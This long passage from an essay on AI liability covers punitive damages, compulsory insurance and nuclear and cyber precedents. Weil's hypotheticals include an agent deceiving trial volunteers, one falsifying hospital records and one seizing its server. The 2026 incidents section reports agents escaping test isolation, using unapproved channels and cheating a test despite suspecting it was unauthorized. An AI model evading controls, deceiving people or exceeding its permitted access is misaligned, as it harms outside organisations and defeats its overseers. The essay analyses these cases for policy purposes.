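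### Making rivals pay

Legislators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may keep out companies with few assets even when their activity is worthwhile. Another approach is to find someone else who can both pay and influence the developer.

Friedman, a law student when he wrote the article, proposes "shared residual liability." If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the harm, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The proposal is based on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

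Suppose Ramakrishnan's $5 billion company has four rivals that would split the remaining $195 billion equally. Each rival expects to pay about $488 million if the company is on the basic regime and about $49 million if it is on the comprehensive one. The company would need only $145 million to justify switching, so even one rival acting alone would gain by paying it to switch. The four could also share safety tools with the company or agree on common standards and audits. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption to make clear that such agreements are legal.

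Some evidence suggests that people who might have to pay for a company's harm do monitor the company. A 2008 court ruling, *Apex Oil*, made it harder for bankrupt companies to shed certain cleanup costs, which left less money for their lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that after the ruling, companies near bankruptcy paid more to borrow and released less of the chemicals it covered. Lenders can ask to see a borrower's records and refuse the loan, but OpenAI has no such power over Anthropic, and neither company wants the other to inspect its unreleased models.

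The proposed formula is also a poor measure of care. Computing power and revenue mostly reflect a developer's size, so a company could halve its risk through better testing and still owe the same share. A careful developer would pay for other developers' mistakes that it could neither see nor prevent, and it might use the antitrust exemption to push out smaller competitors it considered a financial risk.

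Friedman considers the objection that companies will be less careful if others pay for their mistakes. He mainly answers that rivals should pay only after the responsible company has run out of money, so its own incentives don't change. But he worries that waiting that long could destroy a company close to an important safety discovery, or send its staff and technology to someone less scrupulous. Rivals could instead pay earlier, through loans that the company must repay.

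Shared liability would work best for a disaster that one developer could not pay for but the industry could. It would help much less after a pandemic costing $16 trillion, and foreign developers might stay outside the scheme. Friedman acknowledges that it also depends on courts first finding someone liable.

### Making directors pay

The law can also hold the people who run a developer personally liable. Shavell recommends extending liability to people who have their own money at stake and can control what the company does. Directors clearly have that control. Most could pay only a tiny part of the damages from a catastrophe, but the threat of losing their own money could still change their decisions.

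Suppose a director owns 0.1% of the $5 billion company and has $100 million in other wealth, all of which victims could take. Under the basic regime, the director's share of the company's expected cost is $60,000, and a 1% chance of losing the $100 million adds $1 million, for a total of $1.06 million. The comprehensive regime lowers the total to $305,000. The director therefore favors it, even though $100 million is only one two-thousandth of the possible harm, because other shareholders pay for nearly all of the safety spending. A founder with the same outside wealth but 1% of the shares would bear more of that spending, and so would prefer the advanced regime.

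Personal liability can also make directors too cautious. A director with 0.1% of the shares gains only $1,000 from each $1 million in profit, and might block a useful release to protect a personal fortune. Capable people might also refuse to join the board. Companies commonly respond by promising to cover directors' legal losses and buying them insurance. Both remove much of the personal threat, so a law that relies on that threat would have to limit them.

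Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, directors and officers could be liable after a catastrophe if they had not hired competent independent investigators. This would reduce the danger of excessive caution, because a director could avoid liability by hiring such investigators instead of blocking the release. But the directors would face a fault rule even if the company were strictly liable.

Prison can deter someone who has no money left to lose. Shavell lists criminal penalties as a possible remedy, but notes that they are costly for society to impose.

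## Punitive damages for disasters no court could compensate

If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue its developer. A lesser disaster could still do more harm than any developer could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes charging developers for these risks before such a disaster happens. When a model causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate, the developer would pay compensation plus punitive damages for the uninsurable risk it took.

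The scheme needs a dividing line between harm that a court could compensate and harm that it could not. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Weil said that liability policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, though his paper had set the line at $1 trillion. He would start with a low line and let developers raise it. If a developer showed that it could insure itself for $100 billion, only the risk of harm above that amount would count toward punitive damages.

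### Weil's clinical trial

Weil imagines a company that puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly. Instead of telling its human supervisors, it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goal. Its developer presumably believed it would not when releasing it, and could not have been sure the failure would be this mild.

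Suppose training and releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, would make the developer pay a millionth of the loss from human extinction, divided among the patients' cases. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, so the patients would share $80 billion, even without counting future generations.

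Current tort law, read very literally, would instead put the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. When someone dies, their relatives can sue for their own losses, and the estate can sue for medical bills and suffering before death. In almost every state, nobody can sue for the value of the life to the person who died. Extinction would leave no relatives to sue, and if it were quick and painless, there would be no medical bills or suffering to compensate. Weil told Filan that he doubts any court persuaded by the rest of his argument would award zero, but he would like legislatures to change the rule.

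### The formula

Weil calculates the punitive damages for each plaintiff, S, as

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the uninsurable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause, meaning the size of each possible disaster multiplied by its probability.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is all the compensable harm that the conduct could be expected to cause.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. It measures how far precautions against that injury would also reduce the larger risk.
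- EA is the average of that elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, so N is $1 billion. It also has a 1% chance of a smaller incident in which an agent told to shorten a hospital's waiting list falsifies patient records, and 50 people suffer injuries valued at $1 million each. That incident would do $50 million in harm, so CT is 1% of that, or $500,000. If this is the only compensable harm, the two elasticities are equal and cancel out.

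When the incident happens, the patients' compensation is 100 times CT, so under the formula they receive $100 billion in punitive damages, 2,000 times their compensation. The award has to be this large because the developer had a 99% chance of paying nothing. A 1% chance of paying $100 billion costs the developer $1 billion in expectation, the same as the risk it imposed on everyone else.

Weil suggests that a court could estimate CT from the harm the system had actually done by the time the developer withdrew it. In this example, that would make the award too low. CT would be $50 million and the award would fall to $1 billion, so the developer would expect to pay only $10 million for a $1 billion risk. The court needs to use the harm expected at release, which means estimating the probabilities of both the small incident and the disaster.

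### Why the precautions must overlap

The elasticities determine which plaintiffs receive punitive damages. If measures that halve the patients' expected harm also halve the risk of disaster, the elasticity is 1. If those measures cut the risk of disaster by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2.

Suppose the same model is also likely to give some users bad tax advice, causing another $500,000 in expected losses. Better fact-checking would prevent those losses without making a catastrophe less likely, so the elasticity for the tax losses is zero. The elasticity for the patients' losses is 1, because better control of the agent would have protected them and made a disaster proportionally less likely. The average is 0.5. The patients still receive $100 billion in punitive damages, while the taxpayers receive only compensation. If punitive damages did not depend on elasticity, the developer would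 owe half of its expected punitive damages for tax errors, and could spend its safety budget on fact-checking.

### Awards too large to collect

Few developers could pay $100 billion, which brings back the judgment-proof problem. A developer with $20 billion that a court could seize would lose at most $20 billion, so its expected liability from a 1% chance of the incident would be about $200 million instead of $1 billion. This problem is less severe under Weil's scheme when small incidents are likely, because the damages for the same risk are spread over more incidents.

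| Chance of a $50 million incident | Punitive damages needed | Multiple of compensation | Punitive damages a $20 billion developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 billion | 2,000 | About $200 million |
| 10% | $10 billion | 200 | $1 billion |
| 50% | $2 billion | 40 | $1 billion |
| 100% | $1 billion | 20 | $1 billion |

### Estimating the risk

The award also depends on a probability that experts dispute. If the plaintiffs' expert puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 and the developer's expert puts it at one in a million, the first figure leads to a $100 billion award and the second to $1 billion.

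Weil would ask what risk a reasonable person would have estimated at the time of training or release, given what the developer knew or should have known. The jury would have to avoid hindsight, which could push its estimate too high or too low. An accident makes the model look more dangerous than it did beforehand, but it also makes a later disaster less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw or retrain the model.

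Weil accepts that estimating the risk is a "formidable epistemic challenge" but argues that any policy for reducing it needs such an estimate. Regulators who write safety rules must also know which precautions work. He points out that juries already put a price on pain and suffering. He told Filan that their figures can be noisy as long as they are not systematically too high or too low, because a developer cares about the amount it expects to pay.

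That reply works only for a developer that can pay the highest awards. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion, the developer has exactly that much, and half of juries would award $20 billion while the other half would award $180 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer would pay either $20 billion or $100 billion, so the juries' random errors lower its expected payment to $60 billion.

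In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely. He thinks developers may decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. A fixed formula could make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one in which punitive damages rise with the number of items a case meets on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil objects that many items are matters of degree, so juries would still need a lot of discretion, and that nothing justifies weighting every item equally. He would welcome a statute with a better formula if juries could easily estimate its inputs, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to write one yet.

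### What the courts allow

Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, a much higher bar than negligence. Weil wants to drop that requirement for uninsurable risks, since a careful developer can also create them. He relies partly on an older argument by Polinsky and Shavell that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. If only one victim in ten sues, for example, that victim should collect for all ten. Courts have not adopted the idea, and Weil's version would require them to go further, because it would award damages for harm that was risked but did not occur, whereas all ten victims in the example were hurt.

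According to the Institute for Legal Reform (2023), a business lobby that favors limits on lawsuits, Supreme Court decisions since 1994 have established that the Due Process Clause also limits the size of punitive damages, and many states have added their own caps. Four Supreme Court cases bear on whether a court may count harm that never happened.

*TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) is the most helpful case for Weil. An energy company had tried to cheat another out of oil and gas royalties. The jury awarded $19,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 526 to 1, and the Supreme Court let the award stand. A plurality of the justices considered the millions that the victims would have lost if the scheme had worked, and gave the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and happens to break only a pair of glasses.

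In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down a $2 million punitive award to a man who had lost $4,000 because BMW sold him a new car without telling him it had repainted it. The Court said that judges should compare an award with the actual or potential harm, but found that the hidden repainting had not threatened anyone with greater harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court struck down a $145 million punitive award that came on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation would be constitutional, though higher ratios might be allowed when an especially bad act causes only a small economic loss.

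*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is the greatest obstacle. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, although it may consider their injuries when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. It also said that "potential harm" in its earlier cases meant harm the plaintiff might have suffered. Almost all the harm in Weil's N would fall on people other than the plaintiff.

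In the hospital example, a ratio of nine to one would allow the 50 patients $450 million in punitive damages. At a 1% chance, the developer would expect to pay $4.5 million for a $1 billion risk. If the court also counted the patients' own possible deaths in the larger disaster, at $10 million each, their potential harm would be $500 million. Punitive damages of nine times that, or $4.5 billion, would raise the expected payment to only $45 million. The last row of the table shows that even a certain incident would need a ratio of 20 to 1.

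Weil thinks courts are unlikely to make these changes on their own. A state legislature could abolish the recklessness requirement, and he suggests that a statute would also give developers the fair warning that due process requires. He seems right about the warning, but a state statute could not override the constitutional rule in *Philip Morris*, which limits whose injuries a jury may punish. Weil also proposes sending part of the award to an AI safety fund. That would change who receives the money, but the developer would still be paying it for the same reason.

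The plan's political prospects are also doubtful. Weil acknowledges that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always make suing harder. He hopes that a future scare will put bans and moratoriums on the agenda and make his plan look moderate. The plan already has some support. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on AI liability and insurance in the United States, recommends expanding punitive damages to cover catastrophic, uninsurable risks.

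### Whether small incidents come first

The scheme can deter a disaster only if developers expect the same danger to produce a smaller accident first. Weil's examples of such near misses, besides the clinical trial, include a system that scams people to gain resources and takes over the server it runs on before someone shuts it down. People might also catch a system whose goals extend only to its current task, since it would have no reason to avoid detection afterward.

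Weil says that punitive damages can deter developers without an incident ever happening. A developer that expects to pay $100 billion if an incident occurs will try to prevent it, and if the precautions overlap, it will reduce the larger risk too. Filan worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that a model with slightly different traits might still produce a near miss, so the developer would have some reason to guard against the danger. But he conceded that some disasters may have no smaller version. He repeated in a post for LawAI, a research institute, that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to come with a warning.

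How likely a warning is probably depends on the kind of danger. An agent that tends to break into computers will have many chances to do it on a small scale. A terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen may succeed on the first serious attempt, and earlier failures may not injure anyone who could then sue.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small incidents and leave the larger risk alone. Weil told Filan that this worries him, though the formula partly addresses it. If the developer in the hospital example halves the chance of falsified records without making a disaster any less likely, CT also halves, so the punitive damages for an incident double to $200 billion. The developer saves on compensation but still expects to pay $1 billion in punitive damages. Halving the chance of disaster would save it $500 million.

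This reply holds only if the jury knows how much rarer the incidents have become and the developer can pay. The $20 billion developer would lose everything whether the award was $100 billion or $200 billion. Halving the chance of an incident would therefore cut its expected loss from $200 million to $100 million without making the public any safer from the disaster. A developer that prevented all the small incidents would pay nothing for the larger risk.

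### Charging for the risk in advance

Trout would instead require developers to join a government insurance program and pay a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated chance of disaster. In the hospital example, the developer would pay $1 billion at the start instead of facing a 1% chance of a $100 billion judgment. A $20 billion company could afford that fee, and the government would collect it even if no small incident revealed the danger.

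To set the fee, the government would regularly survey independent experts and the developers. It would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Respondents earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If 10% of respondents were expected to call a disaster likely and 30% did, those who gave that answer would score well. In theory, a respondent who expects most of the others to be honest does best by answering honestly. Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. To counter this, Trout suggests paying more for informative answers or leaving out a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee.

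Weil likes taxes of this kind in general and once campaigned for a carbon tax. He told Filan that a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks. If anyone could measure a model's risk accurately before release, the government could simply decide whether to allow it. He thinks people will know more about its risk after the model has done some harm.

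Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of training methods. Such a fee gives a developer a reason to train a smaller model, but little reason to make a model of a given size safer unless the fee also depends on the developer's precautions. Trout makes a similar criticism of the fees that the government charged nuclear plants, which depended only on a plant's maximum power output.

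### The agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI agents caused several incidents that resemble the warnings Weil had in mind. The attack on Hugging Face in July began during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around their isolation controls, shared their findings through unapproved channels, and entered outside systems. They obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It later disclosed that its agents had also accessed data from US government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

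The compensable harm was probably modest. Hugging Face could seek the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems, and anyone whose private data leaked might have a claim. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company would not take legal action, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. Under Weil's formula, a court can award punitive damages only if a victim sues, however serious the larger risk was.

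Others did sue. A public interest law group sued in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Such an order could make OpenAI more careful but would not charge it for the risk it had run. OpenAI says the case has no merit. California sued in November, and OpenAI complained that the state appeared to be singling it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

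The group alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. That allegation could support a claim of recklessness, which punitive damages require today. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent had forbidden internet access, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand its significance. A jury might see either recklessness or poor communication in that account. Recklessness might be easier to argue for a later incident. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI paused training in September after agents escaped again, because its security upgrades since July were insufficient.

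Anthropic's incidents also happened during tests of hacking ability. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported that three models had accessed or interacted with three outside organizations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported that the company found a fourth case in September.

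A court using Weil's formula would probably infer more uninsurable risk from OpenAI's incident than from Anthropic's first three cases. OpenAI's agents worked around barriers and continued even though some had reasoned that their actions might be unauthorized. Better control of such agents would plausibly reduce the risk of a much worse attack, so the elasticity is high. OpenAI could answer that the agents' main goal was just to cheat on a test, but it would have to show that it had good reason to expect such narrow goals beforehand. In Anthropic's first three cases, closing the internet connection would have prevented the harm without changing how the models behave, which suggests a low elasticity.

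These cases also show how the scheme could discourage developers from looking for harm. Two of the three organizations did not know about the access until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed more than 141,000 test records after OpenAI disclosed incidents of its own. A company that might owe billions for each incident would have much less reason to conduct such a review.

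### The evidence a jury would need

To estimate N, Weil would have experts examine specific paths by which a model could cause a catastrophe. They would use one set of tests to estimate the probability that the model is capable of following each path, and another to estimate the probability that it would do so if it could. If those figures were 20% and 0.05%, the chance of disaster by that path would be 1 in 10,000, as in the hospital example. Adding up the expected harm from every path examined gives a minimum for N, since the experts may have missed some. Weil names METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that evaluate AI models, as candidates for the work.

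Anthropic did something similar after its incidents, when it tested two newer models in a simulation of one incident. The newer models took harmful actions much less often than the original model, but still at rates Anthropic found concerning. In every case the model had first stated that its environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world. A jury would face the same difficulty, and a probability as small as 0.05% is hard to measure anyway.

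Punitive damages for uninsurable risk therefore depend on much of the testing that a mandate would require. A developer that chose its own tests would prefer those likely to make N look small. If it ran none, plaintiffs would have to rely on tests run after the harm and persuade the jury that a reasonable developer would have run them before release. If a law required capability tests, plaintiffs would no longer have to prove this, and there would be a record from the time of release, the date that matters for N.

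## Insurers as a check on developers

A law could require every frontier developer to carry enough liability insurance to pay for a serious disaster. Victims could then collect from the insurer if the developer went bankrupt. The insurer would also have money at stake before anything went wrong, so it might demand capability tests, charge careless developers more and refuse to insure the worst. Because no developer could legally operate without cover, an insurer's refusal would have much the same effect as a regulator's refusal to grant a licence.

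Ramakrishnan's developer, with $5 billion in assets and a model that might do $200 billion in harm, chose the basic safety regime when it had no insurance. Suppose the law requires it to carry $20 billion of insurance, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. A disaster would use up the insurance and also wipe out the developer's own $5 billion.

| Safety regime | Price | Premium | Expected loss of the developer's own assets | Total cost |
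|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $400 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| Basic | $10 million | $200 million | $50 million | $260 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | $100 million | $25 million | $175 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | $20 million | $5 million | $225 million |

The developer now chooses the advanced regime, which makes disaster half as likely as the basic regime does. With more than $32.5 billion of insurance cover, it would choose the comprehensive regime.

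This works only if the insurer can tell the regimes apart. If it charged the same premium whatever the developer did, the developer would go back to the basic regime. If the cover also paid for the whole disaster, the developer would have nothing of its own to lose and would spend nothing on safety. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay.

Insurance also depends on liability, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), a set of comments on the working group's draft, criticizes the draft for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause.

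The law professor Mark Geistfeld makes a different objection, in an abstract posted by Robinette. Many injured people already have health insurance, so strict liability would make developers insure injuries that another policy covers, and customers would pay for the duplication through higher prices. That cost is serious for everyday injuries but matters less for a catastrophe, where there may not be enough insurance to cover the victims' losses.

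### What an insurer would need to know

Legislators would first have to decide how much insurance to require. Weil proposes combining strict liability with insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). A developer would need far more cover for a model that could help design a pathogen than for one that could only draft letters.

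Someone must then measure those capabilities. A developer that ran the tests itself could save money by testing less thoroughly. If a regulator or insurer ran them, the law would have created a mandatory capability test. It would be less strict than a test with a passing score, because a bad result would raise the developer's insurance bill without forbidding the release.

The insurer must next decide whom to cover and on what terms, which is called underwriting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists questions an underwriter should ask about an AI agent, including whether it acts or only recommends, how much people oversee it, who manages its risks, and what is in the logs of earlier tests and incidents. The paper's authors include insurers, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Weil. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is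 a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and would gain if this market grew.

Companies often answer such questionnaires wrongly, through misunderstanding or dishonesty. Trout and his co-authors therefore want outsiders to test the systems with benchmarks, trials on realistic tasks and red-teaming. A testing mandate would require much the same work, but here the insurer would choose the tests.

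Insurers usually base prices on past losses. A car insurer has data on millions of crashes, but no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe. Old records would also be a poor guide to new models, so Trout and colleagues suggest using test scores instead. These scores can show that one agent makes fewer mistakes than another, but it is much harder to use them to estimate the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster.

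A developer may release several models during a one-year policy, so the insurer also needs to keep monitoring the developer after the policy begins. For a frontier developer, that probably means access to unreleased models.

After an accident, the insurer must work out whether the model caused the loss and whether many losses count as one event. Billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. The same dispute could arise if a thousand hospitals received the same bad advice from one model. Insurers can also refuse to pay a customer that broke the policy's terms, for example by acting recklessly. That discourages recklessness but could leave victims with only a claim against a bankrupt company, so a compulsory scheme would have to limit such refusals.

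### The Texas drillers

The best evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce harm comes from Texas, which has thousands of small oil and gas producers. Some went out of business and left wells unplugged. A 2001 law made drillers buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could pay for. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs.

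Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of requiring bonds. From March 2002, each firm had to show a bond, a third party's guarantee to pay, when it next renewed its yearly license. The state assigned the renewal months and firms could not change them, so Boomhower could compare small firms' output before and after they needed a bond, while other firms did not yet need one.

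In the study's online appendix, Boomhower reports that the requirement raised the share of firms leaving the industry by about five percentage points, from roughly 11%. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left in 2002, up from 17% a year earlier. Among the largest fifth, the share stayed at about 7%. Oil and gas output at the smaller firms fell by about 5% once they had a bond, and the same comparison showed no measurable drop in the years before and after. The number of wells abandoned by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about 3. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%.

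Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, so insurance worked partly by changing which firms were in the business. In AI, that would be good if reckless developers left, but a small developer might also leave only because it couldn't afford insurance. The Texas insurers could check a driller's record, and plugging a well is familiar work with a fairly predictable cost. An AI insurer would have only a handful of customers to compare, none with a record of catastrophes.

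Companies can also pass a liability on. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that American producers often transfer low-revenue oil and gas wells, especially to firms with lower revenue, and that the new owners are less likely to plug them. An insurance requirement for AI would similarly have to keep applying to a model after one company sold it to another.

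### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring AI catastrophes. In the 1950s, utilities and reactor suppliers wanted limits on their liability before they would build commercial plants. Congress set those limits in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and has extended the act several times, most recently to 2065.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how it works. The owner of a reactor bears all the liability for nuclear damage to the public, even if a supplier was at fault, and after a severe release of radiation it must give up most of its legal defenses. Money for victims comes in two layers:

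- The owner must buy as much private liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million per site.
- If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This layer holds about $15 billion.

A 5% surcharge on the second layer can bring the total to about $16.3 billion. That is the limit of the industry's liability for one accident, and Congress would decide whether to pay for anything more. Victims might also have to wait, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. At that rate, collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years.

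No very large accident has occurred under the act. Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, did more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, while supporters say it guarantees victims money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

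Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that nuclear insurers also made plants safer. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller of the liability cover. It sends specialized engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual owned by its customers that covers damage to the plants themselves. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of this cover per site. The mutual's members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which carries out its own inspections. When a utility's two top executives ignored warnings, the institute took the warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, which led to both executives being fired.

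Insurers also seem to have judged the danger of nuclear accidents well. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that in the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in every 20,000 years.

But nuclear plants were always regulated as well as insured. A utility needed the NRC's permission to build a reactor and again to run it, and the agency could act on an inspector's warning. Trout lists the constant threat of regulation among the reasons the industry policed itself so well, and says that insurance cannot fully substitute for regulation. The plants' safety record therefore cannot show how well insurance would have worked alone.

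### What cyber insurers failed to learn

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) think AI insurance will resemble cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and other computer failures. Insurers have sold cyber insurance for more than two decades, but in Schwarcz and Wolff's view it has done little to make policyholders safer.

Cyber insurers started with too little information about attacks. State laws required companies to report breaches of personal data, but companies kept quiet about most other attacks to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Even good records went out of date as hackers changed their methods. Insurers were surprised by a surge in 2019 and 2020 in ransomware, in which hackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, and they responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

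Insurers sent customers long questionnaires to judge their security. A company could truthfully answer that it used encryption, but the form might not show whether it had set it up properly. Closer inspection would have annoyed customers, who could move to a less demanding insurer. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing.

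Many cyber insurers required encryption, firewalls and two-factor authentication, but they often lacked good evidence about which of these measures worked best. Insurers paid for investigations after attacks, but the lawyers they supplied sometimes kept investigators from recording what protections had been in place, for fear that the other side would use the record in court. As a result, the insurers could not learn from those investigations.

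Schwarcz and Wolff expect each of these problems to return with AI, and some to be worse. If a hacker uses a model to write malware, the victim and its insurer may never find out that a model was involved. Experts agree even less on how to make a model safe than on how to secure a network. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Schwarcz and Wolff are more hopeful about self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and happen often enough for insurers to count them.

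They prefer laws like California's SB 53 that make developers report risks and incidents. They admit that regulators also struggle to know which safeguards to require, but a regulator can at least compel companies to hand over information that insurers lack.

### When insurance does reduce harm

Trout's 2026 essay is a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff. He agrees that AI changes too fast for past losses to be a reliable guide, and that insurance will not work well without help from legislators. He did the research for the essay before joining his current employer, which did not fund it.

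He thinks they overstate the importance of the missing data, since every new risk starts without any. Testers can attack an AI system repeatedly, whereas nobody could cheaply push a real nuclear plant to failure. Cyber insurers have also improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some required protections.

Cyber insurers' scanning is only a partial precedent for testing frontier models. A cyber insurer looks for known weaknesses in fairly ordinary systems, often with help from the cloud companies that host them. An insurer testing a new frontier model would be looking for abilities nobody has seen before, and would need the developer's cooperation.

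Trout also argues that crude premiums are better than none. If premiums rise with a developer's size and the scale of its releases, the developer still pays more for doing more of a risky activity, which would help limit that activity. But like a fee based only on computing power, such premiums would not reward testing, so they would be a poor replacement for a testing mandate.

Trout mostly accepts the criticism about lawyers. He proposes reporting rules and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault and so gives an insurer less to gain from hiding evidence of carelessness. He cites workers' compensation, which made American employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s. Insurers sent safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945 as technology and safety practices improved. However, an insurer could still gain from hiding evidence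 that a model caused the harm, which is usually harder to see than the cause of a factory accident.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout sets out two conditions for insurance to reduce harm despite moral hazard. The customer must already have had too little reason to be careful, perhaps because it could not pay for the harm, was racing its competitors or expected a government bailout. The insurer must also be able and willing to correct the problem.

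He thinks insurers do this best for rare disasters that hurt strangers, which competition for customers does little to prevent. Insurers can't average out the losses from a rare disaster over many small, independent claims, so they have to study its causes and inspect the companies they insure. They do this better when they don't compete with other insurers. An insurer that pays for safety research also benefits its rivals, and one that makes strict demands may lose customers to them.

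Trout therefore recommends requiring only a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual that they own together. He would not let them use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the developer would both fund and control it. A mutual is more independent because no single member controls it. Trout notes that scholars dispute the value of mutuals less than that of ordinary insurers, and cites earlier work that Schwarcz co-wrote.

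A mutual of AI developers would still be harder to run than the nuclear one. Electric utilities mostly sold power in separate territories, so a utility lost little by telling another about a faulty valve. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and would have to trust the mutual's engineers with their most valuable secrets.

Trout also expects insurers to take rare disasters more seriously than young technology companies do, partly because regulators require insurers to hold reserves. European rules require enough reserves to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, which allows for a failure about once in 200 years. An insurer could meet that standard without preparing for an AI catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000.

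### What insurers will sell in 2026

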